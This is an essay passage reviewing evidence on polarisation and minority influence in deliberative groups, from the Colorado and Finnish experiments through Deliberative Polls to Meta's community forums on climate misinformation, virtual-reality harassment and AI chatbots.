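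### Why like-minded groups hardened in Colorado but not in Finland

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports the best-known experiment on group polarisation in political discussion. In it, 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs, met in groups with others from their own city to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative.

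*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reported that even people's anonymous opinions became more extreme after discussion, and that opinions within each camp became more alike. This suggests that participants were not just saying what their groups wanted to hear, so a secret ballot at the end would not have undone the discussion's effect. The experiment had no mixed groups, so we can't infer from it what the same people would have thought after talking to their opponents.

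A larger Finnish experiment in 2012 did include mixed groups, and its results were quite different. Political scientists surveyed a random sample of adults around the city of Turku about immigration and scored their answers from 0 to 14, with higher scores for more favourable views. They left out people who scored near the middle and randomly assigned volunteers to like-minded groups, mixed groups or a control group that only answered surveys. The discussions involved 207 people in 26 groups of about eight. Five groups had only opponents of immigration, ten had only supporters, and eleven had four of each.

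Everyone who came heard the same factual briefing. They then had about four hours for discussion and lunch, with a trained moderator and written rules to respect other opinions, give reasons and keep an open mind. The researchers compared participants' scores from before the event with those at the end of the day.

| Where people were | Opponents of immigration | Supporters of immigration |
|---|---|---|
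| Mixed groups | Up 1.8 points | No significant change |
| Like-minded groups | Up 0.67 | Small rise |
| Control group | Up 0.49 | Down 0.51 |

Opponents of immigration became more favourable to it even when they talked only to other opponents, the reverse of what happened in Colorado. In the mixed groups, 14 of the 44 opponents ended the day on the favourable side of the scale, and none of the supporters ended it on the unfavourable side.

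But the Finnish results are less reassuring when compared with the control group. Opponents who stayed at home also became more favourable, perhaps because the survey made them think about the issue, or because people with extreme scores tend to score nearer the middle when they answer again. Subtracting that change leaves an effect of about 1.3 points for opponents in mixed groups and about 0.2 for those in like-minded groups. Supporters look more polarised by the same comparison, because those in like-minded groups rose slightly while those at home fell by half a point. So although like-minded opponents did not harden their views, the experiment does not show that like-minded groups in general avoid polarisation.

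The strongest opponents were also less likely to turn up, and by chance the opponents in like-minded groups began with milder views than those in mixed groups. Some people may have been reluctant to express hostility to immigrants in a university study. But the surveys were anonymous, and the opponents from like-minded groups had become even more favourable three weeks later.

The two experiments differed in several ways that might explain their different results. Unlike the Colorado groups, the Finnish groups had a moderator, discussion rules and a balanced briefing. The Colorado participants also came from cities with well-known political leanings, while the Finnish organisers did not tell people whether their group was like-minded. The briefing alone probably does not explain the difference. Finnish participants' average score on an immigration quiz rose from 43% to 63%, but opponents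 of immigration who learned more did not change their opinions significantly more than those who learned less.

Individual differences do not seem to explain much of the polarisation either. *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2017) returned to the Finnish data and found that people who became more extreme and people who became more moderate had similar social backgrounds, thinking styles and emotional profiles. Organisers therefore could not have prevented polarisation by screening participants for these traits.

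The presence of the people under discussion may have mattered more. *Internal dynamics at work* (Lindell, 2023) reports that having an immigrant in the group affected the other members' opinions, and that the small number of immigrants was one reason some people moved against immigration. The experiment was not designed to test this, so the finding is only suggestive. But it gives panel organisers another reason to worry about tables with no dialect speaker, where members would judge the dialect's users without meeting one.

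### Testing the ground rules directly

Colorado and Finland differ too much for a comparison between them to show that ground rules prevent polarisation. Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) tested this more directly in another Finnish experiment, reported in *Samtal om svenskan*. In 2014 they recruited 187 Finnish speakers to discuss the status of Swedish, the country's smaller national language. They divided participants into supporters and critics of Swedish, then randomly assigned them to groups that either talked freely or had discussion rules and a facilitator.

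The rules asked members to let everyone speak, listen respectfully, give reasons and stay open to other people's proposals. The facilitator was supposed to remain neutral and step in only when the discussion stalled or lost focus, or when members broke the rules. In like-minded groups, facilitators were also supposed to get people to examine their own arguments and remember that people outside the group might have good reasons to disagree. Opinions tended to become more extreme in the free discussions but not in the facilitated ones.

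*Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) reports the same pattern in face-to-face and online discussions about a linguistic minority. It appears to come from the same project, so it extends the finding to another setting but is not an independent replication.

This experiment provides better evidence for a safeguard than the contrast with Colorado, because like-minded groups in the same country discussed the same subject with and without the safeguard. But Lindell and colleagues deliberately tested the rules and the facilitator together, so the experiment does not show whether the rules alone would have been enough. This matters for a panel with ten tables, because printing ten cards of rules costs much less than providing ten trained facilitators. Lindell and colleagues also note that Sunstein, who is more pessimistic about like-minded groups,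 accepts that moderators, random selection and the absence of a vote can reduce polarisation.

Preventing polarisation may also not be enough for a minority. The Finnish speakers were discussing another group's language, much as the 92 panel members would be discussing the dialect speakers' posts. A facilitator might stop the 92 from raising their average penalty from 6.5 to 8, which would spare the dialect speakers some harm but still leave the penalty far above the 2 they want.

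### Persuasion at randomly seated tables

Panels chosen by lot normally seat people with different views together, so a test of randomly mixed tables is closer to their usual practice. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, studied the 2010 meetings, mentioned earlier, on balancing the American federal budget. The organisers handed out shuffled table-number cards at the door, so some tables leaned left or right by chance and others were evenly divided. The researchers analysed surveys from 2,793 people at 339 tables, typically of about ten people each.

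Participants rated six proposals, such as taxing the rich or cutting defence spending, before and after the discussion. Survey answers vary somewhat even when people's views have not changed, so the researchers used a statistical model to separate real persuasion from this noise. The model estimated how far each person moved along a left–right scale, and how far they moved on particular proposals for reasons the scale did not capture.

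The part of the model that tests for polarisation can be written in simplified form as

$$\text{expected shift of person } i = aH_i + dH_i^2 + \text{other terms}$$

Here $H_i$ is the average position of a person's tablemates before the discussion, with higher numbers for more conservative views. If *a* is positive, people move towards the side their tablemates favour. The model has a separate *d* for liberals, moderates and conservatives. If conservatives became disproportionately more conservative at more conservative tables, their *d* would be positive, and the matching pattern among liberals would make theirs negative.

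The researchers found a large positive *a*, meaning that people responded to the views around them. The values of *d* for liberals and conservatives were not significantly different from zero, so people surrounded by allies did not become especially extreme. On several proposals, people at the same table also moved together in ways that the left–right scale did not explain. Liberals and conservatives who found the discussion informative were the most likely to move towards each other's proposals. The researchers obtained the same causal results from a 2007 event on health care in California, which the same organisation had run in a similar way.

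This test is narrower than Sunstein's definition of polarisation, which covers any further move in the group's original direction. The experiment found no extra acceleration in opinion shifts among like-minded people, but their opinions still depended on the table they were randomly assigned to. A conservative at a very conservative table tended to end further to the right than a similar person at a mixed one.

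That dependence could harm a minority without anyone becoming an extremist. If most people at every table want a stronger penalty for hostile posts, the discussion may move everyone toward that view, including the dialect speakers. The researchers think simple conformity is unlikely because people completed the final survey privately, but answering in private doesn't give people facts that nobody raised at their table.

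Every table had a moderator, discussion rules and balanced reading material, so the experiment could not measure what any of these contributed. Esterling and colleagues attribute the absence of polarisation to this careful design, an explanation consistent with the Finnish test of ground rules. The participants also came through local organisations instead of a lottery, and were willing to spend a Saturday discussing the deficit.

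### Juries for online content

In *Digital Juries* (2020), Fan and Zhang tried two kinds of jury on cases about online content, one using blind voting and the other deliberation. Participants generally thought juries were a fairer procedure than ordinary platform moderation, but disagreed about whether a jury's decision should bind the platform or only advise it.

This is useful evidence about whether users might accept a panel, but a procedure can seem fair to participants and still harm someone who is absent. For example, if dialect speakers make up 8% of the population, a randomly drawn jury of six has about a 61% chance of including none. Judging a particular post is also simpler than setting a weight, which affects millions of posts the jury will never see.

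### From a single session to a panel that sits for months

A citizens' assembly may meet over several months, and members of Aytac's proposed boards would serve for three years, long enough to get to know one another well. Evidence from student teams suggests that they may still treat a quiet member as less capable. In *Strength in Numbers*, Karpowitz, Preece and Stoddard (2020) randomised the number of women in teams that worked together for a semester in an American undergraduate accounting programme. Teammates regarded lone women as less influential, even after the researchers allowed for women's smaller share of the team.

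The researchers then repeated the work in another setting and also varied who led each team. BYU's *Why Team Makeup Matters* describes experiments in accounting and liberal arts classes, where students did a decision-making exercise called "Landing on the Moon". In *Strength in Numbers?*, Karpowitz, O'Connell and colleagues (2023) found that appointing a woman as leader substantially increased women's influence, even in teams with more men. They estimate that either a female leader or a larger share of women more than halved the rate at which individual teammates discriminated against women.

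These experiments support the earlier finding that a woman's influence depends on how many other women are present, and they extend it to groups that lasted for months. They did not compare majority rule with unanimity, so they did not test the more surprising result about voting rules. A panel might take the finding about leaders as a reason to let a dialect speaker chair some sessions. That would be a big change for most panels, because they use neutral facilitators from outside, whereas a student team leader is a member of the team.

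Some problems could get worse the longer a panel serves. Lindell and her co-authors cite Sunstein's view that groups polarise more when their members feel they belong together. Strangers who meet for an afternoon have little chance to develop that feeling, but members of a board that has worked together for two years may feel it strongly. They may also have learned to trust their dissenters. One-day experiments cannot show which is more likely, or whether the same members would be outvoted repeatedly.

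The stakes were also lower for the groups of five, which were dividing a small sum among themselves. Members of a panel that controls a ranking system would get attention from campaigners, journalists and the operator, and would see the effects of their first decision before making the next. A facilitator who can keep a discussion balanced for four hours may find it much harder after an unpopular ruling has made the news.

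Randomised experiments support seating people with different views together and using both ground rules and facilitators. They may also support requiring unanimity at tables where a disadvantaged group has very few members. They provide much less support for balanced briefings alone, or for letting a minority meet separately before joining the full panel, because none of them isolated the effect of either. They did not test rights or vetoes that protect a minority from a hostile vote.

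The organisers of a long-running panel could test some of these variations themselves by drawing lots each weekend to decide which tables must reach unanimity and whether dialect speakers are seated singly or in pairs. They could then measure who speaks and whose concerns reach the final report. A panel of 100 people at ten tables would produce 60 table discussions over six weekends. These would provide less evidence than 60 separate groups because the same people would take part each time, but they would show how the rules work among people who expect to meet again.

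## What records of real deliberations show

Organisers of real mini-publics have kept records of thousands of discussions, and have often surveyed the members before and after. These records cover far more countries and subjects than the experiments, and some concern decisions that a government or company was about to make. The records are weaker evidence about causes, because everyone at an event usually gets the same briefing and follows the same rules.

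### Three ways a group can shift

Luskin and colleagues combined data from 21 Deliberative Polls. Eleven were American, five were British, and the rest came from the European Union, China, Australia and Bulgaria. The polls had 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Each group discussed several issues, giving 2,601 group-issue pairs. Fishkin, a co-author, devised Deliberative Polling and has an interest in its reputation, but the data are public.

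The researchers put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. Suppose a group's average opinion is $m_1$ before the event and $m_2$ after it, and the standard deviation, which measures how far apart the members are, goes from $s_1$ to $s_2$. Then

$$H = s_1 - s_2, \qquad P = (m_2 - m_1) \times S, \qquad D = (m_2 - m_1) \times R$$

*H* measures homogenisation and is positive when members' opinions become more alike. *P* measures polarisation. *S* is 1 if the group's average started above 0.5 and −1 if below, so *P* is positive when the average moves towards the nearer extreme. *D* measures domination. *R* is 1 if the socially advantaged members started above the group's average and −1 if below, so *D* is positive when the group moves in their direction.

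Suppose five members rate their support for a stronger penalty on hostile posts at 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 before a discussion, and at 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 after it. The average rises from 0.60 to 0.66 and the standard deviation falls from 0.23 to 0.15, so *H* is 0.08 and *P* is 0.06. If the two richest members are the ones who started at 0.8, *D* is 0.06. If they are the ones who started at 0.2 and 0.5, *D* is −0.06, even though the ratings are the same in both cases.

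| Pattern | Share of the 2,601 pairs | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarisation | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination (by sex, education, income or all three) | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

These averages are tiny. In a group of twenty, five people each moving a tenth of the scale towards neutral would produce a *P* of −0.025. Advantaged and disadvantaged members tended to move towards each other, and the advantaged moved slightly further, whichever single measure of advantage was used.

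We would also see shares near one half if people changed their answers at random. But random changes mostly cancel out across a whole poll, and average opinion on an issue moved by 0.092, nearly a tenth of the scale. So something at these events was changing people's minds, though it may have been the briefing papers or expert sessions rather than the discussions.

Luskin and colleagues argue that social pressure would regularly produce all three patterns, so their near absence suggests that participants were weighing the merits of the arguments. The evidence does not establish this, because a group can accept a bad argument without moving towards an extreme or towards the views of its richer members. To test whether people moved towards the views best supported by the arguments, the researchers would need to know what each person would think with unlimited information and time, which they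 accept nobody can observe.

The results are also limited evidence about small minorities. The researchers divided participants by sex and at the middle of each poll's range for education and income, so about half the participants counted as disadvantaged. They estimated that domination would still be close to zero if only 20% of a group were disadvantaged, but they did not examine language, religion or ethnicity. If the member who moved from 0.2 to 0.4 were the only dialect speaker at her table, *D* would not show that she had moved the furthest.

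### Parallel movement and reshuffling

Two groups can have the same average and spread of opinions after very different discussions. Suppose four people choose a penalty from 0 to 10.

| Member | Before | After, in parallel | After, reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Cal | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Dee | 9 | 7 | 7 |

Both discussions end with the answers 3, 4, 6 and 7, which average 5, the same as before. In the first, everybody drifts towards the middle and keeps their place in the order. In the second, Cal goes from wanting a strong penalty to wanting the weakest of the four. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, call this second kind of change opinion mixing and measure it with Kendall's rank correlation:

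$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in reversed order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Four people make six pairs. All six pairs keep their order in the parallel discussion, so τ is 1. In the other discussion, Cal changes places with both Ann and Ben, which reverses two of the pairs, so τ is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33.

The researchers applied this to two online Deliberative Polls that Meta ran with Stanford. Both polls had control groups that only answered the surveys. In the 2022 poll, τ was lower among the 6,342 people who deliberated than among the controls on 69 of 71 questions. In the 2023 poll, with 1,529 people deliberating, it was lower on 41 of 44.

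The effect is very consistent but small. In 2022, the median τ was 0.248 after deliberation and 0.296 in the control group, so two randomly chosen people kept their order about 62% of the time if they had deliberated and 65% if they had not. Most of the reshuffling would therefore have happened without deliberation, probably because people answer survey questions somewhat inconsistently.

In the control groups, just answering the survey twice brought people closer together on nearly every question, typically reducing the variance by 6% or 7%. If the same thing happened in the 21 polls in the earlier analysis, which did not use control groups, it could explain more than half of their slight homogenisation. Deliberation had less predictable effects, and in 2022 it left people further apart on 28 of the 71 questions.

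Goyal and colleagues suggest that reshuffling is a sign of real reconsideration, while parallel movement may be conformity. But a minority that gives in to the majority also reshuffles the order. Suppose the eight dialect speakers on a panel of 100 begin with the eight lowest penalties and end up in the middle of the other 92, whose order does not change. Then τ falls from 1 to about 0.85, a larger drop than deliberation caused in either poll. The researchers left out questions about identity, so their analysis cannot show whether minorities moved more.

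### Who speaks and who persuades

Goyal and colleagues also studied transcripts from *Shaping Our Future*, an online Deliberative Poll held over a weekend in May 2021. More than 600 young Americans, mostly students, discussed electoral reform, climate jobs and economic inequality. The researchers had a language model rate 6,232 statements for whether they supported the proposal under discussion, gave examples or anecdotes, and introduced new ideas.

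Groups' opinions moved in the direction of what their members said. On a scale from 0 to 10, opinion rose about 0.8 points more in a group whose average statement was halfway between neutral and supportive than in one whose average statement was neutral. The link was stronger in groups that offered more examples and anecdotes, but offering more new ideas made no detectable difference to it. This fits Young's case for storytelling.

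Some people may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then spoken in favour of their new opinion. The researchers therefore looked separately at participants who had said nothing on a topic, and found a similar but weaker link. The poll had no control group, so the link doesn't prove that the talk caused the change. The statements were also hard to rate. Four human raters all agreed on whether a statement was supportive in only 15 of 40 cases, although the model was usually at least as close to the consensus as any one rater.

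Researchers can also use the same transcripts to look for domination. Among people of the same race and level of education, men spoke for about 34% longer than women on the first day and 54% longer on the second. White participants spoke for 22% longer than others on the first day and 27% longer on the second, and people with at least a bachelor's degree spoke for 30% and 54% longer than people still studying for one. People with less education than the bachelor's students were much more likely to say nothing on the first day, but those who spoke on the second day talked for longer than the bachelor's students. Together these traits explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in speaking time.

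Extra speaking time did not bring much extra influence. The analysis covered 460 pairs of a group and a topic and used 11 definitions of advantaged members, such as men, white people or white men with degrees. Depending on the definition, groups moved towards the advantaged members' initial view in 48% to 58% of the pairs that included such members. Ten of the 11 figures are above 50%, while all the figures from the 21 polls are below it. The definitions overlap, so the ten figures are not independent evidence, but they are consistent with advantaged members having slightly more influence.

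The most expressive quarter of a group had a clear overall effect on other members' opinions on only two of the eight topics, and in opposite directions. Less educated participants seemed to defer to them more on a regional minimum wage and a wealth tax, but less on funding for climate jobs.

### Two school meetings in New Jersey

Public meetings with no facilitator can go much worse. In *Race and Public Deliberation*, Mendelberg and Oleske (2000) analysed videotapes of two such meetings, held in 1995 when New Jersey was considering merging school districts. Englewood's high school was 92% African American and Hispanic, while the schools in the surrounding towns were largely white.

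About 1,400 people came to the meeting in Leonia, one of those towns. All 42 speakers were white, and 41 opposed a merger. They talked about "neighborhood schools", the quality of education and property values, and denied that race was a factor. They used facts selectively. Eighteen speakers warned that property values would fall, although values had risen after mergers in two nearby districts. Several said that Leonia's schools were already integrated, and some cited a figure of 40% non-white pupils that included children from Denmark and Italy.

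The Englewood meeting was racially mixed, and 31 of its 44 speakers supported a merger. The 13 opponents, all white and from the surrounding towns, mostly repeated the arguments made in Leonia. Many Englewood residents heard these as racism in polite language. One parent said that talk of educational quality really meant that Black children were "inherently inferior". Neither side softened, and some speakers were heckled at both meetings. The state later dropped the merger and told Englewood to correct the imbalance itself, with a new magnet school but no state funding.

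Leonia shows how a majority can agree on a policy that harms people who aren't present while believing that it is being fair. A meeting of like-minded people helped a privileged group work out what it wanted, although such meetings are supposed to do this for weaker groups. The duty to give general reasons did not protect the minority either, because the two sides disagreed about which reasons were general. The same could happen on a panel discussing hostile posts, where the 92 may regard "people should be civil" as a neutral principle while the dialect speakers hear it as a complaint about how they talk.

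Neither meeting was a mini-public. Anyone could attend, speakers had five minutes each, and there were no small groups in which opponents had to talk to one another. Mendelberg and Oleske had no before-and-after surveys, so they could not tell whether quieter audience members changed their minds. Their conclusions about hidden racial meaning also depend partly on their own reading of the speeches. The Englewood meeting is still good evidence that putting opposing groups in the same room is not enough.

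### Who turns up

A panel can match the population in recorded characteristics and still have many unusual members. In 2022 Luxembourg's government convened a climate assembly of 60 members and 40 substitutes. *Evaluation report of the 2022 Luxembourg Climate Citizens' Assembly* (Paulis, Kies and Verhasselt, 2024) and *Fair Enough* (Paulis, Pilet and colleagues, 2024) both compared the members with the public.

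| Trait | Members | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 49% | 50% |
| Luxembourg nationals | 52% | 53% |
| Find politics very interesting | 43% | 24% |
| Satisfied with the government | 80% | 60% |
| Name climate change among their top two issues | 87% | 35% |

The polling company had telephoned 1,500 random numbers, but it also advertised for volunteers and invited people who regularly answered its surveys. The evaluators estimate that about 80% of the members came through the advertisements or the survey invitations. A stricter lottery would probably have produced a less unusual group, but it would still have consisted largely of people keen to take part, because most people decline an invitation.

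The application form asked applicants how important climate protection was to them, but the company apparently gave the answers little weight. The evaluators recommend selecting for a range of attitudes as well as demographic traits. A panel on ranking might therefore reserve places for people who rarely use social media or have no interest in how it works. Otherwise, the members might agree easily because they already thought alike. In Luxembourg, the members reached consensus on all their recommendations, and they strongly favoured climate action throughout.

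The assembly sat for eight months, so it also gives some evidence of what happens when members get to know one another. Paulis and colleagues found that members generally felt free and respected, but some participants reportedly became more dominant over time. Members seemed to think less well of the deliberation in the second phase, when groups largely ran themselves. This is only modest support for keeping professional facilitators to the end, because fewer than 60 members answered the later surveys and the subject and tasks had also changed.

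In a survey experiment with 2,250 people outside the assembly, Paulis and colleagues told some of them one fact about its members, such as their level of interest in politics. This had little effect overall on willingness to accept the recommendations. But people who had been sceptical of such assemblies became more willing when they learned that their own group was fairly represented, and enthusiasts became less willing when they learned of an imbalance. An operator that hides a panel's imbalance might therefore keep its supporters at first but risk losing them later.

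Deliberative Polls have also begun to deal with AI regulation directly. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one held in October 2025 with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. They discussed proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about people in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. The organisers compared them with control groups of 273 Americans and 67 Coloradans, which helps separate the effects of the event from those of answering a survey twice.

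The poll was designed to measure general opinion, and it is too small to support many conclusions about minorities. Even for the Colorado group as a whole, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A minority that makes up 4% of the population would have about eight members in the national group and two in the Colorado one.

### What changes when the group must decide

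In both records and experiments, mixed groups with moderators and balanced briefings do not usually become more extreme. This was true across many issues in the 21 polls, and on one issue in the budget meetings that Esterling and colleagues studied. The records and experiments also suggest that people move towards the opinions they hear around them.

The records seem to conflict on whether members' social status affects deliberation. In experiments by Karpowitz and colleagues, women who were outnumbered in their group spoke less under majority rule, and other members saw them as less influential. Elder, Karpowitz and Mendelberg similarly found in *Race, Voice, and Authority in Discussion Groups* that people of colour spoke less and were less likely to mention their own preferences. Yet in the 21 polls, opinions did not regularly move towards the views of men or of richer and better-educated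 members.

These studies' results may differ partly because they measured different things. In *Shaping Our Future*, advantaged people spoke for longer, but other members' opinions moved toward theirs only slightly, if at all. The results probably also differ because the experimental groups had to reach a decision, while members of a Deliberative Poll only fill in a private questionnaire. Someone the others talked over all weekend can still record her opinion at the end, and it counts as much as anyone else's. If the group has to agree on a recommendation, the people who talk most may end up writing it.

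Luskin and colleagues expect a collective decision to make homogenisation, polarisation and domination more likely. They also credit Deliberative Polls' random seating and rule against shows of hands with helping to limit these effects. A citizens' jury could copy both, but it would still have to reach a verdict on the ranking weights. Organisers could test how much having to reach a verdict matters by asking a random half of the tables at a Deliberative Poll to agree on a number before everyone fills in the final questionnaire.

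Records of single events also cannot show whether a minority loses year after year, but they could show whether it loses on many questions within one event. In the 2022 Meta poll, the same people were asked 71 questions, and a group that made up 4% of participants would have had about 250 members. Researchers with access to participants' backgrounds could count how often most members of such a group were on the losing side, and check whether deliberation made that more or less common.

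## Forums run by technology companies

In early 2022 Meta asked 257 Facebook users what it should do about posts that mislead people about climate change without making a claim that fact-checkers could debunk. One option was to rank those posts lower. Meta's later forums covered virtual reality, chatbots and smart glasses, so the 2022 forum is still the closest the company has come to letting a panel set a feed's values.

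Case reports on company forums show what a company did after its forum ended, which laboratory experiments cannot. They are poor evidence about why the company acted, because nobody can observe what it would have done without the forum. Most also come from the company or from organisations working with it.

### The vote on misleading climate posts

Meta hired the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a policy consultancy, to run the forum as three online assemblies. Members came from Brazil, France, India, Nigeria and the United States. Platformer's *Facebook's big new experiment in governance* describes meetings over two weekends where members could question Facebook employees and outside experts on climate and free speech. Meta would not give Platformer an example of the posts it had in mind. Platformer's guess was a post by a popular user asking why it is cold outside if climate change is real.

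Members voted on four options:

- Inform users, for example with a warning or a label giving an authoritative fact.
- Reduce the spread of these posts, for example by ranking them lower or making them harder to share.
- Prohibit them.
- Take no action.

Informing users was the most popular option in all three assemblies and all five countries. Members generally opposed downranking, because they thought it would reduce discussion of climate change. In the United States, members disagreed most about which options were worst. Some strongly opposed doing nothing and others a ban, but members across the political spectrum could accept a label with a link to more information.

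Neither of BIT's accounts of the forum gives vote counts, so readers cannot tell whether downranking lost narrowly or badly, or whether one group of members wanted it much more than the rest. The forum averaged about 51 people per country, so a minority that makes up 4% of a population would have had about two members. The forum included no one without a Facebook account, although these people also have a stake in how well the public understands climate change.

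BIT acknowledged that it had not told the members how well each option was likely to work, and that some had trouble telling false claims from merely misleading ones. Someone who assumes that labels work has little reason to accept the drawbacks of downranking. The members may have had a considered preference for open discussion, or they may have thought they could have reliability without giving it up.

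The members' choice of labels was also convenient for Meta. Labels do not change the ranking formula, so they were unlikely to cause the drop in use that had made Facebook stop demoting "bad for the world" posts. Nothing suggests that Meta or BIT steered the members towards labels, but a panel is more likely to choose the option that is convenient for the company if it does not know whether that option works.

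### Two accounts of one decision

In September 2022, BIT announced that the assemblies had agreed Meta should act to "curb the spread" of problematic climate content. Meta told Platformer that all three groups had reached a similar consensus but would not say what they had decided. The following month, BIT published the four options and reported that members generally opposed reducing the posts' spread.

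The two accounts can just about be reconciled, since a warning label might make people less keen to share a post. But anyone who read only the first would have assumed the members wanted Meta to change its ranking. An engineer working from it might have given reliability more weight, believing the public had asked for this. The OECD's principle that members should have the final say over the wording of their recommendations is meant to prevent such confusion.

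### What Meta did with the answer

In September 2022, Meta told Platformer that teams working on a policy update were considering the result. A month later it told BIT that it had used lessons from the forum in several efforts already under way. It was working with researchers at Monash, Cambridge and Yale to teach users to recognize common techniques for spreading climate myths. It was launching Climate Info Finder, which let people search for trusted information and link to it in a comment thread. It was also expanding its Climate Science Center, a collection of science news and resources on Facebook, and publishing a webpage about its approach to climate content.

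All of these inform people, as the members wanted, but none puts a warning or a fact on the misleading post itself, which was the example given in the winning option. According to ScienceAlert, Meta had opened its climate centre in 2020, so the forum can at most have encouraged the company to keep it going.

Neither tool seems to have lasted. In *Platforms' Policies on Climate Change Misinformation*, a review for the research organisation EU DisinfoLab, Romero-Vicente (2025) found from Meta's public documents that the company had removed both between 2023 and 2025 without explanation or replacement. The evidence is firmer for the Climate Science Center, which was no longer accessible, than for Climate Info Finder, which she elsewhere describes as "no longer highlighted". In February 2026 the Australian Senate compelled two Meta executives to appear before an inquiry into climate misinformation.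 One of them confirmed that Meta no longer funded or managed the centre, the journalist Anthony Klan reported in The Klaxon, a small Australian outlet. Asked why, the executive said he had not been involved in the decision.

Meta updated its page on the forum, *Our Community Forum on Climate Misinformation*, in March 2026. The page describes a pilot that established "proof of concept" but does not mention the vote or any of the follow-up.

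### The end of fact-checking

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using professional fact-checkers in the United States. It replaced them with Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write notes that add context to posts. Meta publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

This did not necessarily reverse the forum's decision, which concerned posts that fact-checkers could not debunk. Meta's rules had excluded opinion content without false claims from fact-checkers' work, so they had never dealt with most of what the members discussed. The executive also told the Australian inquiry that Meta reduces the reach of posts that fail a fact-check. A note instead adds information to a post, so Community Notes is arguably closer in form to what the members chose.

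The weakness of Meta's Community Notes is that it covers few misleading posts. In September 2026 Meta reported that more than 1.4 million American contributors had produced more than 50,000 notes in a year and a half. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculated this as about 0.036 published notes per contributor, and suggested that people who never see their notes appear may stop writing them. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, reported that notes on Instagram covered only 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. Coverage of misleading climate posts may be even lower, because they divide people politically and a note needs support from both sides.

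Meta is now testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries and hopes it will eventually replace fact-checking there as well. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, objected. The board argued that notes often rely on fact-checkers' work and could contribute to real-world harm.

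None of the forums on Meta's June 2026 list was about this change, which is probably the largest Meta has made since 2022 to how it handles misleading posts. The change involves the kind of trade-off the company asked the public to consider in 2022. A company that chooses the questions can consult the public honestly on some matters and still decide the most important ones without public input.

### A poll on harassment in virtual reality

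Meta's next forum, a Deliberative Poll in December 2022, was much larger. More than 6,300 people from 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in the metaverse, a network of virtual worlds that people enter as avatars. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, ran the poll with Meta and BIT. The main question was how far a company should police "members-only" worlds, where people may expect privacy. Participants rated 56 proposals, with arguments for and against each.

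These are some of the results for members-only worlds. All but the first proposal concern worlds with repeated bullying or harassment.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Give platform owners access to video from members-only worlds | 59% | 71% |
| Notify users when they enter | 76% | 85% |
| Make creators take a course in moderation | 67% | 78% |
| Make the worlds less visible to users | 53% | 63% |
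| Stop creators making money from them | 49% | 54% |
| Stop creators inviting more people | 43% | 49% |
| Ban creators from making more members-only worlds | 38% | 45% |
| Remove the worlds | 39% | 43% |

Making a virtual world less visible is much like downranking a post. The climate forum had generally opposed downranking, but 63% of this much larger group supported reducing a world's visibility. People may accept reduced visibility as a response to repeated harassment but not to a misleading opinion. The two groups also differed in countries and format, so the comparison only suggests that an operator shouldn't treat one panel's verdict on downranking as a rule for every kind of content.

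The lab concluded that participants had "declined to endorse" the more severe punishments, including stopping creators from making money, although 54% supported that one. Nobody had said in advance how much support would count as an endorsement. If these had been votes in Ovadya's platform assembly, a company that had made both of his suggested promises would have had to adopt the top three proposals in the table and give a detailed explanation if it rejected either of the next two.

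Meta made no such promise, though 79% of participants were confident that it would take the results seriously. Meta says the forum played "a direct role" in its decision to offer mute assist, a form of automatic speech detection, on Horizon, its virtual-reality service. This is the only product change that Meta names in its overview of the forums. Mute assist applies to public worlds, while the poll was mostly about members-only ones, and it is one of a set of tools available to people who create worlds. It may well be useful, but it doesn't match any proposal in the table.

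### Forums on AI

Since 2023, most of Meta's forums have been about AI. The company looks for topics that are significant, difficult and broad. By "broad" it means that the possible solutions affect "an entire governance category, not just a single product". The weight Facebook's feed gives to engagement probably wouldn't count as broad, even though few settings affect more people.

In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals about how AI chatbots should behave, including whether they should seem human, remember past conversations or be available for romantic relationships. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that Meta chose the four countries. The polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people from its panels, which anyone can join. A third were interested in taking part, and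 about 39% of those invited did so.

The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 50% to 54% in the United States and from 66% to 75% in Spain. It also rose in the other two countries, but by less than in Spain. More participants in all four countries had used a chatbot by the end. Both changes suit a company that makes chatbots, but in Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots repeat biases in their training data also rose by more than 11 percentage points.

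People who had never used a chatbot were generally more cautious than users, especially about letting chatbots say offensive things. The gap usually narrowed after discussion because both groups changed their views. Chang and colleagues also compared participants by gender, age and education. Their section on demographic differences has no comparison by religion or ethnicity, so it cannot show whether religious or ethnic minorities lost on the questions that mattered most to them.

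In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024), Jennifer Broxmeyer, a governance director at Meta, highlighted majority support for chatbots that seem human or use past conversations, as long as people are told. She wrote that Meta's teams "have been reviewing these findings", which could help them plan future work, but she did not name any product changes.

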